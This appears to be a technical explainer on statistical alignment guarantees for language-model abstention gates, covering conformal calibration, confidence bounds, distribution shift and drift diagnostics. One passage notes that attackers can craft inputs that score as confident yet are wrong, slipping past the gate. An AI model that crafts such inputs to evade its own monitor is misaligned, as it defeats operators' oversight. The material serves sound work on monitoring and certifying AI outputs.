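# Diagnostics and warnings for when a statistical alignment guarantee no longer holds

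## What a statistical alignment guarantee promises and what it assumes

A statistical alignment guarantee is a proved upper limit on how often an AI system's outputs fail a stated test of acceptability. A typical guarantee is that at most 10% of the answers the system returns will be wrong. The proof requires a set of past cases for which people already know the right answer, called the calibration set, and future cases that resemble them. It does not require knowledge of how the model works inside. In this literature, "aligned" means only that an output passes the test the operator chose, such as agreement with a reference answer or a good rating from a human reader. The guarantee does not cover the model's goals or anything the test leaves out.

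Suppose an assistant responds to each factual question by either returning one answer or declining and passing the question to a person. A gate makes that choice by comparing a number with a threshold. The operator wants at most 10% of the returned answers to be wrong. Whether the operator can rely on meeting that target depends on where the threshold is set and on what justifies setting it there.

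### Building the gate

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) describes CIC, a simple calibration method that sets the threshold using confidence intervals. CIC starts from an uncertainty score, which is meant to rise as an answer becomes less reliable. The paper uses semantic entropy. The model answers the same question ten times with some randomness, and a second step groups the answers that mean the same thing. The score is the entropy of the groups, −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of answers in each group. If all ten answers name Canberra as the capital of Australia, the score is 0. If eight name Canberra and two name Sydney, it is 0.50, and if they name ten different cities, it is 2.30.

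Semantic entropy measures disagreement among a model's answers, so it can't detect a false answer that the model gives consistently. Ten answers of "Sydney" also score 0. In *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, Lin and Dong (2026) make the broader point that confidently wrong answers can have low uncertainty scores, so the scores of right and wrong answers overlap. The score only ranks answers, so any guarantee has to come from the calibration.

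A guarantee also depends on its alignment criterion, the rule that marks each answer right or wrong. On TriviaQA, a benchmark of trivia questions with free-form answers, Dong and Shinnou count an answer as right if its sentence similarity to the reference answer is at least 0.6. By this rule, the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gets 12.5% of the questions wrong. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) required an exact match with the reference and found an average error of 44% on the same benchmark across five open models, including Qwen2.5-7B. The two studies also used different prompts and sets of models, so the criterion may not explain the whole gap. Still, "at most 10% wrong" could describe very different assistants under the two rules, so readers need to know the criterion to interpret the percentage.

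The operator runs the model on the calibration questions, which gives each answer a score and a mark. For a candidate threshold, the operator looks only at the answers that score at or below it. If 200 answers qualify and 10 of them are wrong, the observed error rate is 5%, but another 200 questions could have given a different rate. The method therefore uses an upper confidence bound, which the true error rate exceeds only with a small probability δ, here 5%.

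Dong and Shinnou offer two formulas for it. The Hoeffding bound adds a margin to the observed rate:

observed rate + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ) = 0.05 + √( ln 20 / 400 ) ≈ 0.137

where n is the number of accepted answers. The Clopper-Pearson bound asks how high the true error rate could be if 10 or fewer errors in 200 are still to have a 5% chance of turning up. The answer is a quantile of a beta distribution, with parameters 11 and 190, and comes to about 0.083. With a promise of 10%, the choice of formula decides the matter: this threshold fails under Hoeffding and passes under Clopper-Pearson. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any quantity between 0 and 1 and takes no advantage of the fact that rare errors vary little. The price is steep. Even with no errors at all, an operator needs 150 accepted calibration answers before the Hoeffding bound drops to 10%, against 29 for Clopper-Pearson.

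Finally, the method picks the largest threshold whose bound is at or below the promised level, since a larger threshold lets more answers through. If no threshold passes, it returns none, which means the method cannot give the guarantee for this model with this score and this much data.

Dong and Shinnou split their data at random into calibration and test halves 100 times. For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA with a promised error limit of 10%, the Hoeffding gate accepted 74.1% of the questions, with an average error of 7.7% among accepted test answers. The Clopper-Pearson gate accepted 83.3%, with an average error of 9.1%. It therefore declined one question in six to lower the error from 12.5% to 9.1%. Kotte shows that a system with base error μ must decline at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of its inputs to reach a target α, which is 2.8% here. The other refusals come from the imperfect ranking and the safety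 margin. With a 5% limit, the Hoeffding gate had no usable threshold in any of the 100 splits.

### The proof covers one procedure and the code runs another

The confidence bound above holds for a single threshold chosen in advance. An operator who tries many thresholds and keeps the most generous one that passes is giving luck many chances. Dong and Shinnou's theorem deals with this in the standard way. It assumes a grid of K thresholds fixed before anyone looks at the calibration results, and it tests each of them at the stricter level δ/K. The chance that any of the K bounds is wrong then stays below δ. This is the Bonferroni correction, and it costs something:

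| Upper bound for 10 errors in 200 accepted answers | One threshold, fixed in advance | Grid of 100 thresholds, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.137 | 0.188 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.083 | 0.12 |

With the correction, the threshold that passed under Clopper-Pearson no longer does.

Their pseudocode instead sorts the calibration answers by score, tests every observed score as a candidate threshold at the uncorrected level δ, and keeps the last one that passes. They justify dropping the correction by calling this fixed-sequence testing. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) sets out two conditions for that method. The order of the tests must not depend on the calibration data, and testing must stop at the first threshold that fails. Under these conditions, a false certificate requires the first bad threshold in the sequence to pass, which is a single event with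 probability at most δ. The pseudocode continues after failures and accepts any later threshold that passes, so each bad threshold adds another chance of a false certificate.

It is hard to tell from the published numbers how much this matters in practice. Neighbouring thresholds accept nearly the same answers, so the tests are strongly correlated and the true risk of a false certificate grows far more slowly than K times δ. The average errors stayed under 10%, but an average over splits does not measure how often a calibration set yields a bad threshold, which is what the theorem limits. If the results are roughly normal, a mean of 9.1% with the reported standard deviation of 0.7 points would put about one split in ten above 10%. Part of that spread comes from noise in the test halves, so this does not prove a violation. Dong and Shinnou acknowledge that the theory strictly requires a grid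 fixed in advance, and that scanning the observed scores requires a further correction.

The scan is not difficult to repair, but for some scores it takes more than stopping at the first failure. If no two answers share a score, the lowest observed score accepts only one answer. No bound based on one answer can pass, so a scan that started there would end immediately without finding a threshold. Semantic entropy is less prone to this problem because all questions on which the ten answers agree score 0 and are accepted together. Kotte scans a fixed grid, starting with the most reliable answers, considers only thresholds that accept at least 20 calibration answers, and stops at the first failure. *I-CALM* (2026), a study of abstention in language models, runs the scan from several starting points chosen beforehand and splits δ equally among them.

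Scanning every observed score to choose a threshold can break a guarantee even when the data do not change. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a constructed case for LEC, an earlier method from some of the same researchers. Like CIC, LEC scans every observed score and keeps the largest that passes, but it guarantees an average error rate and uses a running tally of errors instead of a confidence bound. In the constructed case, uncertainty scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Answers are right below 0.10, wrong from 0.10 to 0.20, right again up to 0.60 and wrong above that. The guaranteed error rate is at most 20%. Thresholds up to 0.125 meet this limit, as do those between 0.50 and 0.625, but those between 0.125 and 0.50 exceed it. With 25 calibration answers, summing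 over all 3,276 ways the answers can fall into the four bands gives an error rate of 20.8%.

That overshoot is small and the distribution is artificial, but the calculation is exact and the calibration and test data come from the same source. The overshoot occurs because the tally can go up or down as the threshold rises, falling with each additional right answer and rising with each additional wrong one. A lucky run can therefore bring a bad threshold back under the limit. Lin and Dong (the latter also CIC's first author) ran into the same problem a month after CIC and claim control only in the limit of a large calibration set.

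A different mismatch arises when the calibration set includes several answers to the same problem. In the data behind *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (2026), each problem has 4.74 answers on average, and errors on answers to the same problem have a correlation of 0.45. An assistant that gets one version of a question wrong tends to get the others wrong. By the usual formula for clustered samples, 200 such answers carry about as much information as 75 independent ones. A bound that uses n = 200 is then too low, again without any shift in the data.

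### Exchangeability and the rank of a new case

Most of these guarantees assume that calibration and deployment examples are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Quantum Machine Learning* (2025) describes this as the test point having "no special status amongst the calibration data".

Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than independent draws from one distribution, as *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes. Cards from a well-shuffled deck are exchangeable, although each card changes the odds for the next. Dong and Shinnou state CIC's guarantee under exchangeability, but their proof treats the error count as binomial, which assumes independence. *COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025), the forerunner of CIC, uses the same Clopper-Pearson bound and assumes independent draws explicitly.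 An operator of either gate should check for independence, not just exchangeability.

What exchangeability buys directly is a statement about ranks. If nothing distinguishes the new case from the old ones, its score is equally likely to land at any position among them. Split conformal prediction, the most widely used method of this family, turns that into a guarantee. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give the recipe. Suppose the assistant faces multiple-choice questions and assigns a probability to each option:

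1. For each of n calibration questions, compute a score that is high when the model does badly, such as one minus the probability it gave to the correct option.
2. Take q, the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉/n quantile of those scores, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With n = 500 and α = 0.10, this is the 451st smallest score.
3. For a new question, keep every option whose score is at most q. These options form the prediction set.

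The correct option's score is equally likely to have any of 501 ranks, and the set contains the correct option whenever that rank is 451 or lower. The probability of this is 451/501, just over 90%. This result holds even if the model is bad, but a bad model produces sets too large to be useful.

The same ranking gives the conformal p-value, which measures how unusual a new case is. It equals the number of calibration scores at least as extreme as the new one, plus one, all divided by n + 1. If 4 of 999 calibration questions have an uncertainty score at least as high as the new question's, the p-value is 5/1000, or 0.005. Under exchangeability, the p-value is at or below any level u with probability at most u. *ConfHit* (2026) states this property for scores where low values are unusual. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) uses such p-values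 to test whether a new sample comes from the same distribution as a reference set. It also notes that the p-values depend on one another because they share one calibration set, so a set that is unrepresentative by chance distorts all of them.

### Selecting trustworthy outputs from a batch

A 90% coverage guarantee for prediction sets is an average over all questions. If an assistant returns only some of its answers, the guarantee does not imply that 90% of those are right. *Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) presents a method designed for the selected answers. Its motivating example is a model that drafts reports on X-ray scans, where doctors should see only the drafts that a human expert would have endorsed.

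The method splits the labelled data in two. On one part it trains an alignment predictor, a small model that estimates how well an output will do on the alignment criterion. The other part serves as the calibration set. For each new output it computes a special conformal p-value:

p = (1 + number of calibration outputs that failed the criterion yet have a predicted score at least as high) / (calibration size + 1)

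Suppose that 4 of 999 calibration outputs both failed and had a predicted rating at least as high as the new output's. The p-value is again 0.005. A failing output would rarely get such a high rating, so here a small p-value is evidence that the new output does not fail.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure then decides how many outputs to release. It sorts the m p-values in the batch and finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most αk/m. With 100 outputs and α = 0.10, the method can release 60 of them if the 60th smallest p-value is at most 0.06. If each new output is exchangeable with the calibration outputs, given the rest of the batch, the expected share of released outputs that fail the criterion is at most α.

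Conformal Alignment limits the expected share of errors among accepted outputs, averaged over possible calibration sets and batches, so any one batch may do worse. CIC instead aims for a threshold whose long-run error rate is below α for all but a fraction δ of calibration sets. In the COIN paper, Wang and colleagues object that Conformal Alignment must compare every new output with the whole calibration set and that it rejects many correct answers. A fixed threshold suits an assistant that answers questions one at a time, while the batch method suits a hospital that processes a day's scans together.

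### Average guarantees and guarantees for each input

Every guarantee so far applies only on average over questions. Suppose 90% of the assistant's accepted answers concern general knowledge and are wrong 5% of the time, and 10% concern drug doses and are wrong 40% of the time. The overall error rate is 8.5%, so the guarantee of at most 10% errors holds, but it doesn't limit the error rate for users who ask about doses.

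*Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) found this pattern in a related setting, where a calibrated filter deletes doubtful claims from a model's response. After filtering, responses were substantially less likely to be correct when their subjects were probably rare in the model's training data. Without strong assumptions about the data, a guarantee that holds exactly for each individual input requires prediction sets too large to be useful. A guarantee for each of several groups is possible if the operator names the groups in advance, for example by medical field or source of the question, and calibrates so that the guarantee holds within each group.

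A guarantee on the average error rate can also fail when the mix of questions changes, even if the model does not. In the example above, if the share of dose questions among accepted answers rises from 10% to 20%, the error rate becomes 12% and the guarantee no longer holds, though the model answers every kind of question as well as before. Separate guarantees for each group would still hold, provided the operator had chosen the right groups.

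### Why nobody notices

When a guarantee fails, the gate gives no warning. It keeps comparing scores with a threshold fixed weeks or months earlier, without checking whether the answers are true. Kotte describes the same problem in data extraction, where a model pulls the wrong medication from a clinical note with full confidence and no later step flags the error. In Kotte's tests, thresholds calibrated on one dataset and applied to another missed their target in 14 of 16 cases.

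Suppose the assistant returns 1,000 answers a day and the number of wrong ones rises from 80 to 250. The logs still contain 1,000 accepted answers with low uncertainty. The acceptance rate may not change, because a model can be consistently wrong about new material, and its answers then have low semantic entropy. The errors become visible only when someone labels the answers, either by checking them against a reference or by reviewing and rating them. Most answers are never labeled, because people ask an assistant when they don't have the answer themselves.

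Even when the procedure is sound, a guarantee can fail in three ways. First, the mix of questions or their correct answers may change after calibration, which is called distribution shift. Second, an attacker may craft inputs that receive a low uncertainty score and a wrong answer. Because these inputs are chosen deliberately, they are not exchangeable with the calibration data. Third, a question may be ambiguous, with several defensible answers or none. The alignment criterion then judges a reply by whichever reading the reference answer adopted, so the resulting error rate may not describe what the user wanted to know.

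## Listing the conditions and testing them before deployment

Before the assistant goes live, its operator can list every condition on which the guarantee rests and check as many as possible. For the question-answering assistant and its gate, such a register could look like this:

| Condition | How it fails | What the operator can observe | Does the check take labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind of inputs | New users or topics arrive, or the right answer to an old question changes | Topics, wording and uncertainty scores of recent questions, next to those of the calibration questions | Not for new questions; yes for changed answers or a higher error rate |
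| Same model version and decoding | The provider updates the model, or an engineer changes the temperature or the number of sampled answers | Version and settings in the logs; scores on a fixed set of calibration questions, run again | No, until recalibration |
| Same context | A new system prompt, retrieved documents or a long conversation now precede the question | The prompt template; scores for the same questions with and without the added text | Not for a change in scores; yes for its effect on errors |
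| Same judge | A different similarity model, cutoff or team of raters marks the answers | Marks from the old and the new judge on the same stored answers | Yes, human marks, to learn which judge is right |
| Enough calibration data | The gate's threshold rests on few accepted answers, or on many versions of the same question | The number of accepted answers, after an allowance for related questions | Yes, but the calibration set already has them |
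| Procedure run as proved | The code scans thresholds or chooses weights in a way the proof does not allow | The code, and its results on simulated data | No |

A hosted model can change while its name stays the same, so a version number is not enough for the second row. The operator can keep 200 calibration questions and rerun them every week. Semantic entropy is calculated from ten random answers, so individual scores will vary even if the model hasn't changed, and the operator has to compare the two full sets of scores. Reruns also help with the third row, since a question's score may change once other speakers in the conversation have agreed on an answer.

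For the last row, the operator can run a test without real data. They invent a distribution of scores and errors and calculate the true error rate at every threshold. They then run the gate's own code on 1,000 simulated calibration sets and count how often it picks a threshold with a true error rate above 10%. If the guarantee allows a failure probability δ of 5%, that should happen about 50 times at most, so a count of 120 would reveal a fault in the procedure.

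The condition in the first row is the hardest to check. The right answer to a question about who holds an office can change while the question's wording and uncertainty score stay the same, and only fresh labels reveal the change.

### How much coverage a shift can cost

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, proved a limit on how much coverage conformal prediction loses when the data are not exchangeable. The limit uses the total-variation distance between two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. For prediction sets with a nominal coverage of 1 − α and n calibration cases,

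coverage ≥ 1 − α − (1/(n+1)) × Σ d(R(Z), R(Zⁱ))

Z is the sequence of calibration cases followed by the new case. Zⁱ is the same sequence with the new case and calibration case i swapped, R converts each case to its score, and d is the total-variation distance. If the data are exchangeable, a swap does not change the distribution of the sequence, so the usual guarantee holds. If the cases are independent and the new case's distribution is at distance d from that of the calibration cases, each term in the sum is at most 2d − d².

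Suppose that a hospital starts to use the assistant and contributes 5% of its traffic, while the other 95% still resembles the calibration questions. The distance is then at most 0.05. The formula allows a loss of 9.75 points, which leaves a guarantee of about 80%. This is too pessimistic. Barber and colleagues mention a simpler argument, in which the loss is at most the distance between the real data and some exchangeable data. Here that gives 85%. For a plain mixture like this one, the operator can do the sum directly. The familiar questions keep their 90% coverage, and the new ones have none at worst:

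0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.855

Overall coverage is therefore at least 85.5%, but coverage on the hospital's questions may be zero. If it is, 145 prediction sets out of 1,000 a day would miss the right answer instead of 100, and 50 of those 145 would be for the hospital's questions.

A gate that returns only some answers can do worse than this, because the new questions may make up more than 5% of those it accepts. Suppose it accepts 83% of the familiar questions, with 10% errors among them, and all 50 hospital questions, with wrong answers to each. About 129 of its 839 answers are then wrong, or 15.4%. If a stricter gate accepts only 20% of the familiar questions and the rest is unchanged, 69 of its 240 answers are wrong, or 29%.

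The same contamination does much less harm in the calibration set. Barber and colleagues show that if the calibration cases are independent and each has a 5% chance of coming from some arbitrary other source, an error rate of 10% rises to at most 0.10/0.95, or about 10.5%.

The distance in the formula is between distributions of scores, not raw inputs. If users start typing in lower case, every input changes but the scores may hardly move, in which case the guarantee loses little. However, the scores that matter for coverage depend on the right answers, which new traffic lacks, so the operator usually can't calculate the distance. *PromptShift-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) applies the bound to a stream of changing prompts. It limits the distance by how far the prompts have moved, multiplied by an unknown constant, and describes the result as "not a computable certificate". *On a Probability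 Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) replaces total variation with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the shares of scores that two distributions place below any one cutoff. That distance is often much smaller, which generally makes the bounds tighter, but calculating it still requires scores from the new cases.

The bound also does not show whether coverage will rise or fall. Coverage rises, for example, if the new questions are easier than the old ones. Barber and colleagues say that nobody can determine the direction in advance without further assumptions, and they leave open whether a method could use a particular dataset to tell whether its coverage is likely to hold.

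Before launch, an operator can test the guarantee on past data. Barber and colleagues did this with 3,444 records of electricity transfers between two Australian states. They predicted each record from the earlier ones, with a coverage target of 90%, and standard conformal prediction covered 85.2%. After they shuffled the records at random, which makes them exchangeable, the same method covered 89.9%. The difference must come from the order of the data, and most of it arose in one long stretch when the transfers were noisier. An operator with a year of labelled questions can run the same comparison by calibrating on the first months, counting errors in the later ones, then shuffling the questions and repeating the test. This only reveals the kinds of drift that have already happened.

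### When to refuse a certificate

CIC returns no threshold when none passes. This result is useful information, as a study of robots shows, though an operator may be tempted to loosen the target until a threshold passes.

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure monitor for models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. At every step, a small network computes a failure score from the model's internal activations, and the monitor raises an alarm if the score reaches a threshold. The threshold is chosen with Learn-then-Test, which treats each candidate as unsafe unless the calibration data give strong evidence that it is safe. The monitor must keep alarms during successful attempts within a limit and catch a minimum share of failures before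 they happen, meeting both targets at once with 90% confidence. If no candidate threshold passes, the monitor abstains.

They did this 14 times in simulation, with 158 to 209 calibration episodes each time. To test on unseen tasks, they held out either individual tasks, all tasks that paired a skill with a particular kind of target and setting, or all tasks that used a given skill. For comparison, they calibrated the same monitor with max-conformal, a simpler method that sets the threshold from the highest scores of successful attempts and controls only false alarms.

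| Limit on false alarms | Early detection certified alongside it | Runs with a Learn-then-Test certificate | Certified runs within the limit, unseen tasks | Max-conformal runs within the limit, familiar tasks | Max-conformal runs within the limit, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | 0 of 14 | – | 8 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| 15% | 15% | 7 of 14 | 6 of 7 | 8 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| 20% | 35% | 7 of 14 | 5 of 7 | 8 of 14 | 3 of 14 |
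| 25% | 35% | 8 of 14 | 6 of 8 | 8 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| 30% | 45% | 7 of 14 | 6 of 7 | 8 of 14 | 0 of 14 |

Every certified run met both targets on familiar tasks. On unseen tasks, 40% to 86% of certified runs stayed within the false-alarm limit, across all the limits tested, up to 50%.

The comparison somewhat favors Learn-then-Test. Max-conformal only guarantees a false-alarm rate within the limit on average over calibration sets, so some individual runs will exceed it. With a limit of 20%, its average on familiar tasks was 19.2%, which met the guarantee. Learn-then-Test is designed to keep each run below the limit, so it leaves a margin, and its average in the certified runs was 10.4%. On unseen tasks the averages rose to 15.5% for Learn-then-Test and 37.2% for max-conformal. The margin absorbed part of the shift, but no theorem guarantees this, and it reduced early detections on familiar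 tasks to 58%, compared with 73% for max-conformal. The 14 runs also used only ten distinct sets of unseen tasks, so the shares are rough.

On a real robot, Podolinsky and colleagues had only 12 to 14 successful attempts for each calibration, too few to certify a useful pair of targets in most runs. Even if none of 14 successful attempts triggers a false alarm at a threshold fixed in advance, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 15.2% at 90% confidence.

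Abstention of this kind protects against weak evidence about familiar cases but not against unfamiliar cases, because the calculation uses only calibration data. Two of the seven certified runs with a 20% limit exceeded it on unseen tasks. The operator therefore has to refuse on other grounds too. If the hospital is about to join and the calibration set contains no hospital questions, the condition in the first row of the register is false, and a certificate from the gate's software does not cover the hospital.

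### Predicting failure from calibration data alone

Two studies from 2026 tried to tell in advance where coverage would collapse. One found a useful signal and the other did not.

Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, studied eight prediction tasks from one company-style supply-chain dataset, such as choosing the payment terms for an order. The training data came from before February 2020, the calibration data from February to July 2020, and the test data from after July 2020, well into the COVID-19 pandemic. The models were gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Lee measured how far each model relied on a single input feature. SHAP, a standard method, divides every prediction into contributions from the features, and SHAP concentration is the top feature's share of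 the total:

| Task | SHAP concentration | Drop in coverage (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 54.2% | 77.1 |
| Shipping conditions | 50.7% | 71.6 |
| Shipping point | 48.8% | 18.5 |
| Sales group | 47.3% | 71.2 |
| Sales office | 42.6% | 0.1 |
| Delivery terms, per item | 28.9% | 11.3 |
| Plant | 23.9% | 10.6 |
| Delivery terms, per order | 23.7% | 8.5 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.833. Standard tests detected a change in the data in all eight tasks, but the measured size of the change had almost no relation to the drop (a correlation of at most 0.19).

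The worst failures were for shipping conditions and sales groups, because the main feature in both cases was the sales document number, and only 2% of its values appear in both the training and the test data. A model that relies on document numbers has little useful information when new documents arrive. Coverage barely changed for the sales-office model, which also used the sales organisation, a feature whose values overlap by 61%.

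Lee suggests treating a concentration above 40% as a warning, and counts the sales office and the shipping point as false positives. Calling the shipping point a false positive is generous, since its coverage fell from 91.2% to 72.7%, which few operators would accept. The 40% threshold also comes from these same eight tasks, where the number of possible answers predicts the drop in coverage nearly as well as concentration does, with a correlation of 0.743.

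With eight more datasets from other fields, the correlation was 0.853, and the number of answers no longer explained the correlation. But four of the eight had no real shift, so their coverage would be expected to stay stable whatever their concentration. Among the four with a documented shift, the method flagged a forest-cover dataset whose coverage fell by 81.8 points, but missed a network-intrusion dataset whose coverage fell by 15.9 points on average. The other two had low concentration, and their coverage stayed stable. These results are encouraging, but the test was small.

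Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, examined CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP, three families of models that label images by matching them to text descriptions. They calibrated prediction sets for 90% coverage on ordinary photographs of 1,000 kinds of objects, then tested them on sketches of the same objects. Overall coverage was about 86%, close to the figure in the hospital example, but it varied widely between classes. For the worst class, no set contained the right label, and 10% to 12% of classes had coverage below 70%. With 50 sketches per class, practically no class would fall that low by chance if true coverage were 90% for every class.

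They then tested whether they could predict from the photographs which classes would fail on sketches. For each class they measured coverage, accuracy, the model's confidence and the probability it gave to the right label, but none of these had a correlation above 0.19 with failure on sketches. Accuracy on the sketches had a correlation of about 0.70, but measuring it takes labelled sketches. Setting a separate threshold for each class from the photographs didn't help either, because those thresholds had little relation to the ones needed for sketches. Raising the target from 90% to 99.9% increased coverage for CLIP's worst class only to 31%, and the average set contained 453 of the 1,000 labels.

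The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Lee compares whole models to predict which will lose the most coverage overall, while Sharma and Dutta compare classes within one model. The diagnostics also differ, since SHAP concentration describes what a model depends on, while the measures taken on the photographs describe how well a model performs on familiar data. The studies agree that performance on familiar data did not predict the later loss of coverage. In Lee's calibration period, coverage was between 84% and 100% for every task, but it later dropped to 12% for one of them.

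The type of model also matters. Lee found a correlation of only 0.43 for neural networks and 0.30 for random forests, which average many independent trees and so rarely depend on one feature. Image models are neural networks with thousands of pixels as input, and no single pixel is comparable to a document number. Neither study tried the other's diagnostic, and Sharma and Dutta say their result does not rule out a better predictor built from the same photographs.

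A language model is also a neural network, so Lee's results give an operator little reason to rely on SHAP concentration for the assistant itself. It could still be worth computing for a small boosted-tree model that decides which answers to release, such as an alignment predictor trained for Conformal Alignment. The operator should expect problems if that model's main feature is something like a customer number or a date.

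### Finding weak subgroups with a labelled pilot

An operator who can label some questions from the intended use can test coverage more directly. In *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) train a classifier to predict from the input alone whether the prediction set will contain the right answer. If coverage is 90% for every kind of question, no classifier can do better than always predicting a 90% chance. A classifier that does better identifies questions on which coverage differs from the target.

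The procedure runs as follows:

1. For each labelled question, record 1 if the prediction set contained the right answer and 0 if it did not.
2. Divide the questions into five parts. Train the classifier on four of them, apply it to the fifth, and rotate until every question has a prediction from a classifier that never trained on it.
3. Where the classifier predicts coverage below 90%, take 0.90 minus the record. Where it predicts coverage above 90%, take the record minus 0.90. Average the results.

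If drug-dose questions are again 10% of the total and have 60% coverage, while the rest have 93.3%, overall coverage is 90%. A classifier that recognises dose questions would give an average gap from 90% of 0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.033 = 0.06, so coverage is off by six points for the average question. The method can also separate under-coverage from over-coverage, and the operator will care mostly about the 0.03 that comes from under-coverage on dose questions. The same calculation works for the gate if the record includes whether an accepted answer was right.

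An imperfect classifier finds only part of the deviation, so in expectation the result is a lower bound on the true value. A clearly positive result therefore shows that some group has the wrong coverage. A result near zero may mean that coverage is even or that the classifier was too weak to find such a group.

Older measures do worse because they divide the inputs into clusters and rely on the weak group falling into one of them. Braun and colleagues tested this on artificial data with eight features, only one of which affected coverage. With 1,500 labelled cases, their method estimated a deviation of 0.091 against a true value of 0.098, and about zero for a second set of predictions with perfectly even coverage. The common clustering measure gave nearly the same result for both, 0.016 for the uneven predictions and 0.014 for the even ones. On eight real datasets, boosted trees recovered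 about twice as much of the deviation as clustering did, in under three seconds per thousand cases. All these experiments used tables of numbers and categories. For text, Braun and colleagues recommend a good text classifier or one that works on embeddings (numerical summaries of the text), but they did not test either.

The labels should come from the setting where the assistant will work. In the audit of image models, the classes that were weak on photographs were mostly different from those that failed on sketches, so an operator who reused the old calibration questions in a pilot could identify the wrong groups. The pilot also needs enough questions from each group. If the hospital sends 5% of the traffic, a pilot of 1,500 questions contains about 75 from the hospital. If the prediction sets missed on all of them and the classifier recognised them, they would add 0.045 to the average.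 A pilot of 100 questions would contain about five, too few for a classifier to learn from, so the operator would do better to collect and label hospital questions separately.

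## Comparing recent inputs with the calibration data

Labels for live answers are scarce, but every question that reaches the assistant has an uncertainty score. The operator can compare the scores of the last 100 questions with a reference sample of scores from the calibration period. If the two samples differ by more than chance would explain, the live questions probably no longer resemble the calibration questions on which the guarantee is based. The reference sample has to stay fixed, because if the operator kept updating it with recent questions, a slow drift would enter the reference too, and the comparison might never reveal it.

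### The largest gap between two sets of scores

The usual test for a single number such as semantic entropy is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test. Its statistic is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between the window and the reference, where F is the share of scores at or below a cutoff x:

D = max over x of |F_window(x) − F_reference(x)|

Suppose the assistant's ten sampled answers all agreed on 60% of the calibration questions, but on only 40% of the last 100 questions. Questions with full agreement score 0, so the gap at x = 0 is 0.20, and D is at least 0.20.

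D responds to changes in the average, spread or shape of the scores, but *The Calibrated Kolmogorov-Smirnov Test* (Moscovich Eiger, Nadler and Spiegelman, 2013) notes that the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test lacks power in the tails of a distribution. For example, if the share of questions with an entropy above 2 rises from 1% to 4%, very uncertain questions become four times as common, but the gap at that cutoff is only 0.03. This weakness matters less for the gate, because it declines such questions anyway.

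A more important limitation is that the test uses only scores, which cannot reveal consistent wrong answers or right answers that have changed since calibration.

### How many scores the test needs

With n reference scores and m scores in the window, the textbook threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate is approximately

1.358 × √((n + m) / (n × m))

For 500 reference scores and a window of 100, this gives 0.149, so a gap of 0.20 raises an alarm.

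If the hospital joins with 5% of the traffic, as in the coverage example, 95% of the scores in the window come from the familiar distribution and 5% from a new one. The expected share of scores below any cutoff can therefore change by at most 0.05, and it changes that much only if the hospital's questions all score higher, or all score lower, than the familiar ones. The threshold is three times this maximum change, so an alarm would be due more to chance than to the hospital.

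| Reference scores | Window | Threshold at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.192 |
| 500 | 100 | 0.149 |
| 500 | 1,500 | 0.070 |
| 500 | endless | 0.061 |
| 5,000 | 100 | 0.137 |
| 5,000 | 1,500 | 0.040 |

With 500 reference scores, the threshold can't fall below 0.061 however large the window is, because 500 scores estimate the reference distribution only to that precision. A larger reference doesn't help much either if the window stays at 100. To bring the threshold down to 0.05, the operator needs 1,476 scores in each sample, or 5,000 in the reference and 866 in the window. The test would still miss many shifts of this size, since the observed gap varies around the true one. The hospital's questions are also unlikely to lie entirely at one extreme. If they spread over the upper half of the familiar scores, the gap is 0.025, and each sample has to grow to about 5,900.

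Reference scores don't require labels. If the operator drew 500 calibration questions at random from 20,000 logged ones and had people label those 500, the operator can add the other 19,500 to the reference just by running the model on them.

### Comparing the questions themselves

A hospital question can get the same uncertainty score as a trivia question. To detect a change of subject, the operator can compare embeddings, which place questions with similar meanings close together. The standard statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It relies on a kernel, a function that measures how similar two embeddings are, most often

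k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

This equals 1 for identical embeddings and approaches 0 for distant ones. The width σ is often the median distance between pairs. The estimate, which *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives in full, amounts to

MMD² = mean similarity within the reference + mean similarity within the window − 2 × mean similarity between the two

If pairs within the reference have a mean similarity of 0.50, pairs within the window 0.54, and mixed pairs 0.47, MMD² is 0.10. If both samples came from the same source, mixed pairs would be about as similar as the others and MMD² would be close to 0.

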